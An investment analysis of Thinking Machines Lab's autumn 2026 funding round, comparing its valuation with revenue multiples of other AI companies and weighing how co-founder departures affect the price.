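| Revenue today | Investors' result | Revenue needed | Growth needed | Years of tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Money back | $3 billion | 10 times | 2.1 |
| $100 million | Money back | $3 billion | 30 times | 3.1 |
| $300 million | Three times the money | $9 billion | 30 times | 3.1 |
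| $100 million | Three times the money | $9 billion | 90 times | 4.1 |

These figures assume that the company sells no more shares, which is unlikely given its computing plans. If later rounds reduced the new investors' stake by a quarter, tripling their money would require a valuation of $180 billion and revenue of $12 billion. Revenue of $3 billion would fall slightly short of the estimated rent on a quarter of the planned gigawatt of computing capacity.

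Some AI companies have grown this fast. Modal's business grew more than 15 times in a year, according to its chief executive. Cognition's annualised revenue rose from $73 million in June 2025 to $492 million in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026), and had almost reached $900 million by September. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* gives a lower starting figure, $37 million in May 2025. Revenue seldom doubles in a month, so one of those two figures may have its digits reversed. Some of Cognition's growth also came from buying Windsurf, a rival coding tool, in July 2025.

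FutureSearch sees closer precedents for Thinking Machines in Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run open models for other businesses. Their revenue grew from under $300 million to roughly $1 billion in 12 to 18 months. If Thinking Machines grew at that pace from $300 million, it would reach $3 billion in two to three years.

FutureSearch itself expects slower progress. Its median forecast for the end of 2027 is $450 million, with a 10% chance of less than $150 million and a 10% chance of more than $1.3 billion. Even $1.3 billion is less than half of what the company would need at 15 times revenue, though it would have more time to get there. FutureSearch gives several reasons for caution:

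- Other companies can host Inkling and keep the revenue from running it.
- In a survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, open models below the frontier received under 5% of what businesses spend on access to language models.
- The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling by about 47% a quarter.

If that last trend continued for a year, prices would fall by 92%, and Thinking Machines would have to sell 38 times as many tokens of the same quality to triple its revenue. In practice, customers tend to move to stronger models and use more tokens for each task, as Inkling 2 Small requires, so spending may not fall nearly as fast as prices.

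The forecast depends heavily on current revenue. FutureSearch raised its median forecast from $175 million in August to $360 million after TechCrunch's report, according to its *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*. Anyone who believes The Information's figure should expect more than $450 million, because $450 million would be growth of only 50% in 15 months.

### Other companies priced in autumn 2026

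Accel has recently helped set the price of two AI companies with known revenue. In September, it and Andreessen Horowitz led a round that valued Cognition at $48 billion, or about 53 times revenue, according to The Next Web's *Cognition’s valuation doubled in 15 weeks*. Modal has more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Stanciuc, so its October round, in which Accel invested, valued it at a little under 16 times revenue.

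Both companies were growing very quickly, and the most likely reason for the difference in their multiples is what they sell. Modal has to pay cloud providers for much of the computing power it rents out, while Cognition sells a finished coding agent and can charge for the work the agent does. Tinker is closer to Modal's business than to Cognition's, so Modal's lower multiple is probably the fairer comparison. To justify a $40 billion valuation, Thinking Machines would need revenue of about $2.5 billion at Modal's multiple, or $750 million at Cognition's.

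Baseten may be an even closer match. It rents out Nvidia servers and helps businesses train, customise and run mostly open models, according to Palazzolo and Roof's *AI Inference Provider Baseten in Talks to Raise $1 Billion*. Baseten has said its revenue grew 20-fold in the year to June, but it has not published the amount.

Other developers have obtained high prices with little or no revenue. Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots, was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion in October, before it had any revenue (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026). Its rival Skild AI was valued at $14 billion in January and passed $100 million in annualised revenue in September. Mirendil, which is building AI agents that do AI research, announced a $1 billion round in November. It did not disclose its valuation, but reports in September had mentioned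 $5 billion (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026).

Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, was also seeking $5 billion at a similar valuation. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, reported the talks on the same day as Business Insider's story about Thinking Machines. None of Isomorphic's drugs had reached human trials.

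| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $45 billion with the new money | $100 million to $500 million | 90 to 450 | November | Reported as under way |
| Modal | $15.75 billion | Just above $1 billion | Just under 16 | October | Announced |
| Cognition | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 | September | Announced |
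| Baseten | $26 billion and $30 billion | Not public | Unknown | October | Reported, not announced |
| Skild AI | $14 billion | Above $100 million by September | Under 140 | January | Announced |
| Physical Intelligence | About $20 billion | None | None | October | In talks |
| Mirendil | $5 billion, from reports | Not public | Unknown | November | Announced without a price |
| Isomorphic Labs | Up to $50 billion | Not public | Unknown | November | In talks |

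Skild's multiple was higher when investors set the price, because the revenue figure is from eight months later.

At $300 million of revenue, Thinking Machines would cost almost three times as much per dollar of revenue as Cognition and more than nine times as much as Modal. Investors must therefore be paying for something besides the present business, presumably the research team and the models it may build. The prices of Physical Intelligence and Mirendil give a rough idea of what investors will pay for a research team and its future models alone.

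The two parts almost add up to the price on the most favourable assumptions. Revenue of $300 million at Cognition's multiple is worth $16 billion, and a research laboratory as valuable as Physical Intelligence adds $20 billion, for a total of $36 billion. On the least favourable assumptions, revenue of $100 million at Modal's multiple is worth $1.6 billion and a laboratory as valuable as Mirendil adds $5 billion, for a total of under $7 billion. The $36 billion figure is somewhat inflated because Cognition also trains models, so its multiple already includes the value of that research.

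The $40 billion price is therefore near the top of the range implied by these companies, and at least half of it depends on research that has not yet succeeded. FutureSearch gives a 6% chance that a Thinking Machines model will enter Artificial Analysis's top ten before 2028. The top ten is hard to enter because the same few models hold several places at different settings, and the company's first Vera Rubin systems are not due until early 2027. Still, the forecast suggests that investors who are paying for a frontier laboratory will have to wait for one.

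### How much of the rise comes from the market

The new price is about 3.3 times the seed price. Among AI companies with known revenue, valuations have mostly not risen as a multiple of revenue, so the increase doesn't seem to come from investors paying more for every AI company. Cognition's valuation nearly doubled between May and September, but so did its revenue, and the multiple stayed at about 53. Modal's valuation rose to 3.4 times its earlier level in five months, while use of its service tripled. If revenue grew in line with use, its multiple rose only from about 14 to just under 16.

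More recent offers may support the opposite conclusion. By late October, investors were offering to value Cognition at $70 billion to $80 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*). At 53 times revenue, that valuation would require annual revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. If Cognition's revenue had not reached that level in seven weeks, investors had become willing to pay a higher multiple.

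Prices have also risen for companies without revenue, where they depend more on investors' mood. The deal Physical Intelligence has discussed would value it at 1.7 times its price in a round earlier in the year. A rise of that size would have taken Thinking Machines from $12 billion to about $21 billion, and the company's own progress would have to account for the remaining 1.9-fold increase. The market and the company would then each account for about half of the rise. But Mirendil's reported price rose fivefold between June and September, and a market rise that large would account for all of Thinking Machines' increase. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes another laboratory that reached a $6 billion valuation without a product, so high prices for research teams are not confined to a few famous names.

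Thinking Machines has also done a good deal since the seed round to justify a higher price. A fair guess is that about half of the increase comes from the general rise in prices, but the evidence would also fit a much larger or smaller share.

Trades in the company's existing shares are a reason to doubt the price. In August 2026, sales on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, implied a value of about $13.5 billion, according to FutureSearch. Weeks later the company was seeking a valuation of $40 billion. The Forge buyers were paying only about 12% more than the seed investors had, although Tinker had been on sale for ten months and Inkling had been released.

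The usual discount on such marketplaces explains only part of that gap. Sellers are often employees with ordinary shares, and a handful of trades can set the price. But adjusting the $45 billion headline valuation for Gornall and Strebulaev's average overvaluation of 56% for ordinary shares still gives about $29 billion, more than twice the Forge figure. Accel may also have known more than buyers in August, who had no reliable revenue figure because the first reports came in September. That explanation will look weak if shares on Forge still trade far below the new price after those reports.

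### Limits of the comparison

A headline valuation can be higher than the average price investors pay. Baseten's investors are buying in two stages, at $26 billion and the headline $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*). If they put in equal amounts at each stage, the average is about $27.9 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that venture firms were using such rounds to push up valuations. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a three-stage round that valued Gimlet Labs at about $3 billion, 16 times its previous valuation in PitchBook's records. No report suggests that Thinking Machines is selling shares at more than one price. The contracts are still worth checking for multiple prices, because if half the money came in at $30 billion and half at $40 billion, the average would be only $34.3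 billion.

The revenue figures aren't uniform either. Modal and Cognition announced theirs, but Thinking Machines' come from unnamed sources, and none of the three has published audited accounts. A buyer may also ignore revenue. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, one of Cognition's main rivals, and a large company that wants its own open models could have similar reasons to overpay for Thinking Machines.

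The table also leaves out companies that asked for a high price and failed to get it, because they seldom announce the failure. This makes high multiples look more normal than they are. Thinking Machines was one of these companies in late 2025.

The investors behind these prices also overlap. Accel led the rounds for Cognition and Modal too, and Andreessen Horowitz backed both Cognition and Thinking Machines. If Accel is overpaying for all three companies, comparing them with one another will not reveal it. Listed companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, would be a more independent check, because their accounts are public and many unconnected investors trade their shares every day.

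## The departures and how investors could weigh them

At least half of the $40 billion price depends on research that Thinking Machines Lab has yet to do, so investors need to know who will do it. Of the six co-founders, only Murati and John Schulman are still there. The table lists the four who left and Sam Schoenholz, who was on the wider founding team but was not a co-founder.

| Person | Left | Went to | Latest known move |
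|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026; next employer not known |
| Barret Zoph, co-founder and chief technology officer | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz, co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | January 2026 | OpenAI | No later move reported |
| Lilian Weng, co-founder | July 2026 | OpenAI | No later move reported |

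Meta approached Tulloch after it had tried and failed to buy the whole company, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. The press put the offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous". A Thinking Machines spokesperson said Tulloch was leaving for personal reasons. Eleven months later he was leaving Meta too, having stayed until it launched its Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

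Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all returned to OpenAI on 14 January 2026. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that Murati fired him two days after he said he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. By June Zoph was leaving OpenAI again, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026) reported that he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in August. Metz had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs a few days earlier, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

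Weng, who said she was stepping down because of stress and illness, rejoined OpenAI within days. She now works on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026).

Within a year, three of the five had left their next employer or were about to. Researchers at this level change jobs often, so their exits are weaker evidence of trouble at Thinking Machines in particular. But that turnover is also a risk for an investor who is paying for a team, because their replacements may not stay long either.

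### A third of whom?

News coverage of the November round often mentioned that a third of the team had left. Стаценко's summary gives this figure without specifying which team. A reader who applied it to the whole company would conclude that about 50 people had left.

Around 13 members of the founding team, including three of the six co-founders, had left since the company's launch, according to a May 2026 Business Insider article relayed by The American Bazaar. Meta hired seven of those who left, OpenAI five and xAI one. FutureSearch, citing the same article, puts the founding team at 42 people, so about 31% had left over roughly 15 months. Weng's exit in July would bring the total to 14, or a third of the team, if nobody else from that group has left.

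Nobody seems to have published a new count since. In August, The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* again gave the share as roughly a third, as did the November articles. The fraction therefore fairly describes the founding team up to the summer, but it doesn't cover people who joined later or anyone who left quietly in the autumn.

Meanwhile the company had grown to around 140 employees by April, according to daily.dev's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. By May it had more than 150, over four times as many as at its launch, according to Business Insider's source. If 28 founding members remain, they make up less than a fifth of the staff.

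Headcount doesn't measure experience, but some of the new hires are senior. Soumith Chintala, who came from Meta and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer, co-created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build models. Piotr Dollár, also from Meta, helped create its image-analysis model Segment Anything. Others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and the self-driving car company Waymo. Thinking Machines also recruited from xAI, which lost more than 50 researchers and engineers after SpaceX bought it, according to Wayt in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*.

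FutureSearch could confirm that between five and nine of the lab's employees had held senior research posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They include Schulman; Alexander Kirillov, who led OpenAI's multimodal group; and Rowan Zellers, who led work on video perception for GPT-4o. FutureSearch's median forecast for August 2027 is eight, so it expects new hires roughly to offset further exits. The count probably understates the lab's talent. It leaves out Chintala because he came from Meta, and OpenAI gives most of its researchers the same job title, which makes seniority hard to prove.

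### Why they left, and whether those reasons still apply

Pay was probably the main reason for the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January exits had "more to do with money than otherwise". The American Bazaar reported that some offers to founding members reached nine figures over several years.

Thinking Machines could offer shares that might one day be worth as much as its rivals' offers, but its staff could not easily sell them. Google and Meta give researchers listed shares that they can sometimes sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing stock market listings in January.

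The timing of share awards also made it easier to leave. Start-up employees usually earn their shares over about four years but get none if they leave within the first year, a rule known as a one-year cliff. Most of the founding team passed the one-year mark in late 2025 or early 2026 and could then leave with part of their shares.

The Next Web reasonably doubts that pay fully explains the departures, because the founders' shares were already worth a great deal. But that value was on paper and depended on the company's success. A founder who was less optimistic about the company than outside investors were would have found a rival's offer more attractive. So even if founders left for money, their exits could be some evidence that insiders had doubts about the company.

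Kahn and Goldman suggest two further causes, a shortage of computing power and the lack of a clear product plan. The former OpenAI researcher confirmed that staff had been frustrated about product direction but said the company had recently resolved the problem. Both problems have eased since January. The company has released four models, arranged to deploy Nvidia's systems, and signed a cloud deal with Google worth billions of dollars for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips.

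Competition over pay continues. Thinking Machines advertises engineering salaries of $350,000 to $475,000. Sam Agre, who runs a recruitment firm, told Business Insider that the company's ordinary employees were so hard to lure away that he put offers of $1.5 million in cash "and up" in the subject line of his messages to them. This is mildly good news for investors, since it means most people were turning down large sums.

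### Did the departures sink the $50 billion talks?

The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that departures were "part of why" the earlier attempt failed. It gave no source, and its own dates fit the claim poorly. The article said other investors had walked away ten months earlier, which would be November 2025. Tulloch was the only one of the five people in the table who had left by then. His exit was public a month before Bloomberg reported the talks, so investors discussing $50 billion already knew about it.

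Reports from January are stronger evidence, because they indicate that the talks were still under way when Zoph left. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* described the company as still pursuing the $50 billion valuation that week, and cited The Information's report that investors had grown uneasy. Palazzolo, who covered the story for The Information, wrote that several of the company's investors had told her they were "caught completely off-guard". Five people, including the chief technology officer, left within a few days, which would have given an investor about to sign good reason to stop and ask questions.

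That is evidence of alarm, but no investor is on record as having withdrawn because of it. The investors Palazzolo quoted already owned shares and may not have been the ones deciding whether to pay the new price.

Investors would have had reasons to refuse even if nobody had resigned. At the time, Thinking Machines had no model of its own and only one product, Tinker, which had opened to all customers only in December 2025. The company was asking for more than four times its seed valuation after about five months.

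Trouble with the fundraising may also have contributed to the departures. Simo said OpenAI had been working on the January hires for several weeks, so the discussions probably began in December, while the fundraising was under way. Senior staff would have known if it was going badly, which would have given them a reason to consider other offers. The former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the fundraising by hiring people in the middle of it. That is an unnamed person's guess at her motives, but like the other accounts, it assumes that investors would care about the departures.

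Later events suggest that the departures were not the main obstacle. Nvidia invested within two months of the January exits, although at an undisclosed price. Weng left in July, and by early September Accel was in talks to invest at a $40 billion valuation. If investors had objected mainly to the loss of founders, losing another should have made it harder to raise money. In the meantime, the company had released its first models and signed its computing deals, and valuations had risen for AI companies generally. Most likely, investors in late 2025 found the price hard to justify, and the January exits gave those still considering it a reason to give up.

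### The case for paying more anyway

An investor buying in at a $40 billion valuation can argue that the departures matter less than they would have a year earlier, because less of the price now depends on any one person. In July 2025 investors were paying for a team with no product. By late 2026 the company had a running service, four models, revenue and access to scarce chips.

A third of the founding team left within about 17 months of the launch, so investors who had valued the company only on its people would have had to lower their valuation.

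The company has the assets listed in the claim about 2026, but they explain only part of the price. The most favourable comparison, with Cognition, supports a value of about $16 billion on revenue of $300 million. The remaining $24 billion must come from future research, which depends on the staff. The computing contracts don't account for that $24 billion either, because the Nvidia partnership is largely a plan to spend money, and a gigawatt of chips is of little use without people who know how to train large models on them.

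A crude per-person calculation supports the same point. The seed round's pre-money valuation of $10 billion was $238 million for each of the 42 founding members. At $40 billion and 150 employees, the figure is $267 million, though the company has probably hired more people since May, which would lower it. An investor could therefore see the new valuation as nearly the same price per person for a larger team.

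The argument that the company's valuation depends less on individuals is stronger for some parts of the business than for others, and Tinker is its best example. Joshua Gross, an engineer who helped to build and launch Tinker, has left, and the service kept running, added new models and reached annualised revenue of at least $100 million. Customers who rent a fine-tuning service care about its price and reliability, and an organisation with good engineers can maintain both after the original builders leave.

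The argument fails for Murati herself. The company may now rely more on her and less on its other founders. She reportedly controls the board, and the other founders' exits have left more of the company's reputation resting on her. The Next Web concludes that investors at a $40 billion valuation are buying her judgement.

### What the later models prove

The company released all of its own models after the January exits, which is the most direct evidence that it can work without the people who left. This evidence is limited because a large model takes many months to plan and train, and the people who left may have done part of that work.

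Thinking Machines released the first Inkling model on 15 July, six months after Zoph left and about two weeks before Weng's return to OpenAI became public. In January the company was already planning to release its own models that year, according to The Decoder. Zoph led technical work until he left, so he, Metz and Schoenholz probably helped shape the model. Its release shows that their colleagues could finish it without them.

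Inkling-Small came out on 30 July. The team started training it later than the first Inkling, so the people who left in January contributed less to it. But Weng left shortly before the release and may have worked on it until the end.

Inkling 2 Small, announced on 5 November, is better evidence. It came nearly ten months after the January exits and more than three months after Weng's. It uses a new way of splitting text into tokens, which normally requires training a model from scratch. The company therefore almost certainly completed a full training run without Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz, and the result was much better than the previous model. Weng may have contributed to the early stages. The company will probably not release a large model planned and trained entirely without her until 2027.

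Even a good record of releases wouldn't show how much better the models would have been if the founders had stayed. Inkling 2 Small scores less than half as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. It is a smaller, cheaper model, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of the team, but FutureSearch thinks the gap could make the company less attractive to the best researchers. If so, weaker hiring would lead to another weak model.

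### Rivals can hire the rest

The remaining staff are largely free to follow their colleagues, because California, where the company is based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Meta has been the most determined recruiter. It began recruiting the founding team after Murati rejected its takeover offer. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts that offer at $1 billion. This looks too low for a company that investors valued at $10 billion, excluding their new investment, in the same year, so the offer may have come much earlier or the figure may be wrong.

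The new round would only partly help with pay. An employee who owned 0.1% of the company after the round would have shares worth $45 million at the headline price, a strong reason to stay until they have vested. But matching a $1.5 billion offer would take 3.3% of the company, and four such offers would take 13.3%, more than the new investors are buying for $5 billion.

A higher valuation also makes recruitment harder in one respect. New employees usually receive options to buy shares at roughly their current value, so they gain only if the price rises. Someone who joined in 2025 has already had most of a threefold rise, but a person joining after the round has to believe that a $45 billion company will be worth considerably more.

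Former members of the founding team have taken what they learned to OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google. Trade-secret law forbids them to hand over confidential documents or methods, but they will still remember which experiments failed. The damage from leaks is probably modest, since those companies were mostly ahead already and anyone can download the Inkling models. Thinking Machines has published little about its training data, however, so leaks about that could still hurt it. The greater harm is that its remaining researchers can no longer ask the people who made the early decisions why they made them.

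### Investors' stated reasons

No investor in the new round has publicly argued that products have replaced people as the basis of the price. That is an inference from the order of events. Accel has given no reasons, and only figures are known from what Andreessen Horowitz told its own investors.

The clearest statement from an investor is about the team. When Nvidia invested in March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab quoted Jensen Huang's praise for "a world-class team to advance the frontier of AI". Chief executives almost always offer such praise in joint announcements, so the quote is weak evidence. But Huang said it two months after the chief technology officer had left, so if he was sincere, he thought the people who remained were worth backing. Nvidia's other stated reason, support for American open-source AI, has more to do with the company's products and strategy.

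Kahn and Goldman wrote that venture capitalists generally dislike seeing founders leave. That is plausible, but they did not identify any investor who turned Thinking Machines down. The idea that Nvidia is paying to create demand for its chips is also commentators' interpretation. Investors deciding whether to join the round can't infer from Accel's decision to lead it that Accel weighed the departures and found them unimportant. Accel may have had better information, or it may have wanted a large stake in an American developer of open models.

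### Putting a price on the risk

For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that another group of senior researchers leaves within two years, and that this would halve the value of the company's future research. If that research accounts for $24 billion of the $40 billion price, the expected loss is $3 billion, or 7.5% of the price. On the least favourable comparison, current revenue supports only $1.6 billion of the price, so research accounts for $38.4 billion and the expected loss is $4.8 billion, or 12%.

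The probability and the damage are both guesses. Doubling the probability would double the discount, but the discount would still be smaller than the uncertainty about revenue. The departures are a reason to bargain over the price and terms, but on these assumptions they are not enough reason to refuse the deal.

The new investors can also reduce the risk before they pay. They could ask Schulman, Chintala and a few other leaders to accept a new vesting schedule, so that they would forfeit some shares if they left early. They could pay in instalments that depend on certain people staying, though a company with several interested investors would resist. And they should ask for facts that the company has and the press does not:

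- the names of the people who led the training of Inkling 2 Small, and how many of their shares have yet to vest
- the share of employees hired since the launch who have already left
- the number of people who have turned down offers from Meta or OpenAI since July

Turnover among later hires may be the most useful of these. More than four-fifths of the staff probably joined after the founding team, and no public source reports how long they stay.
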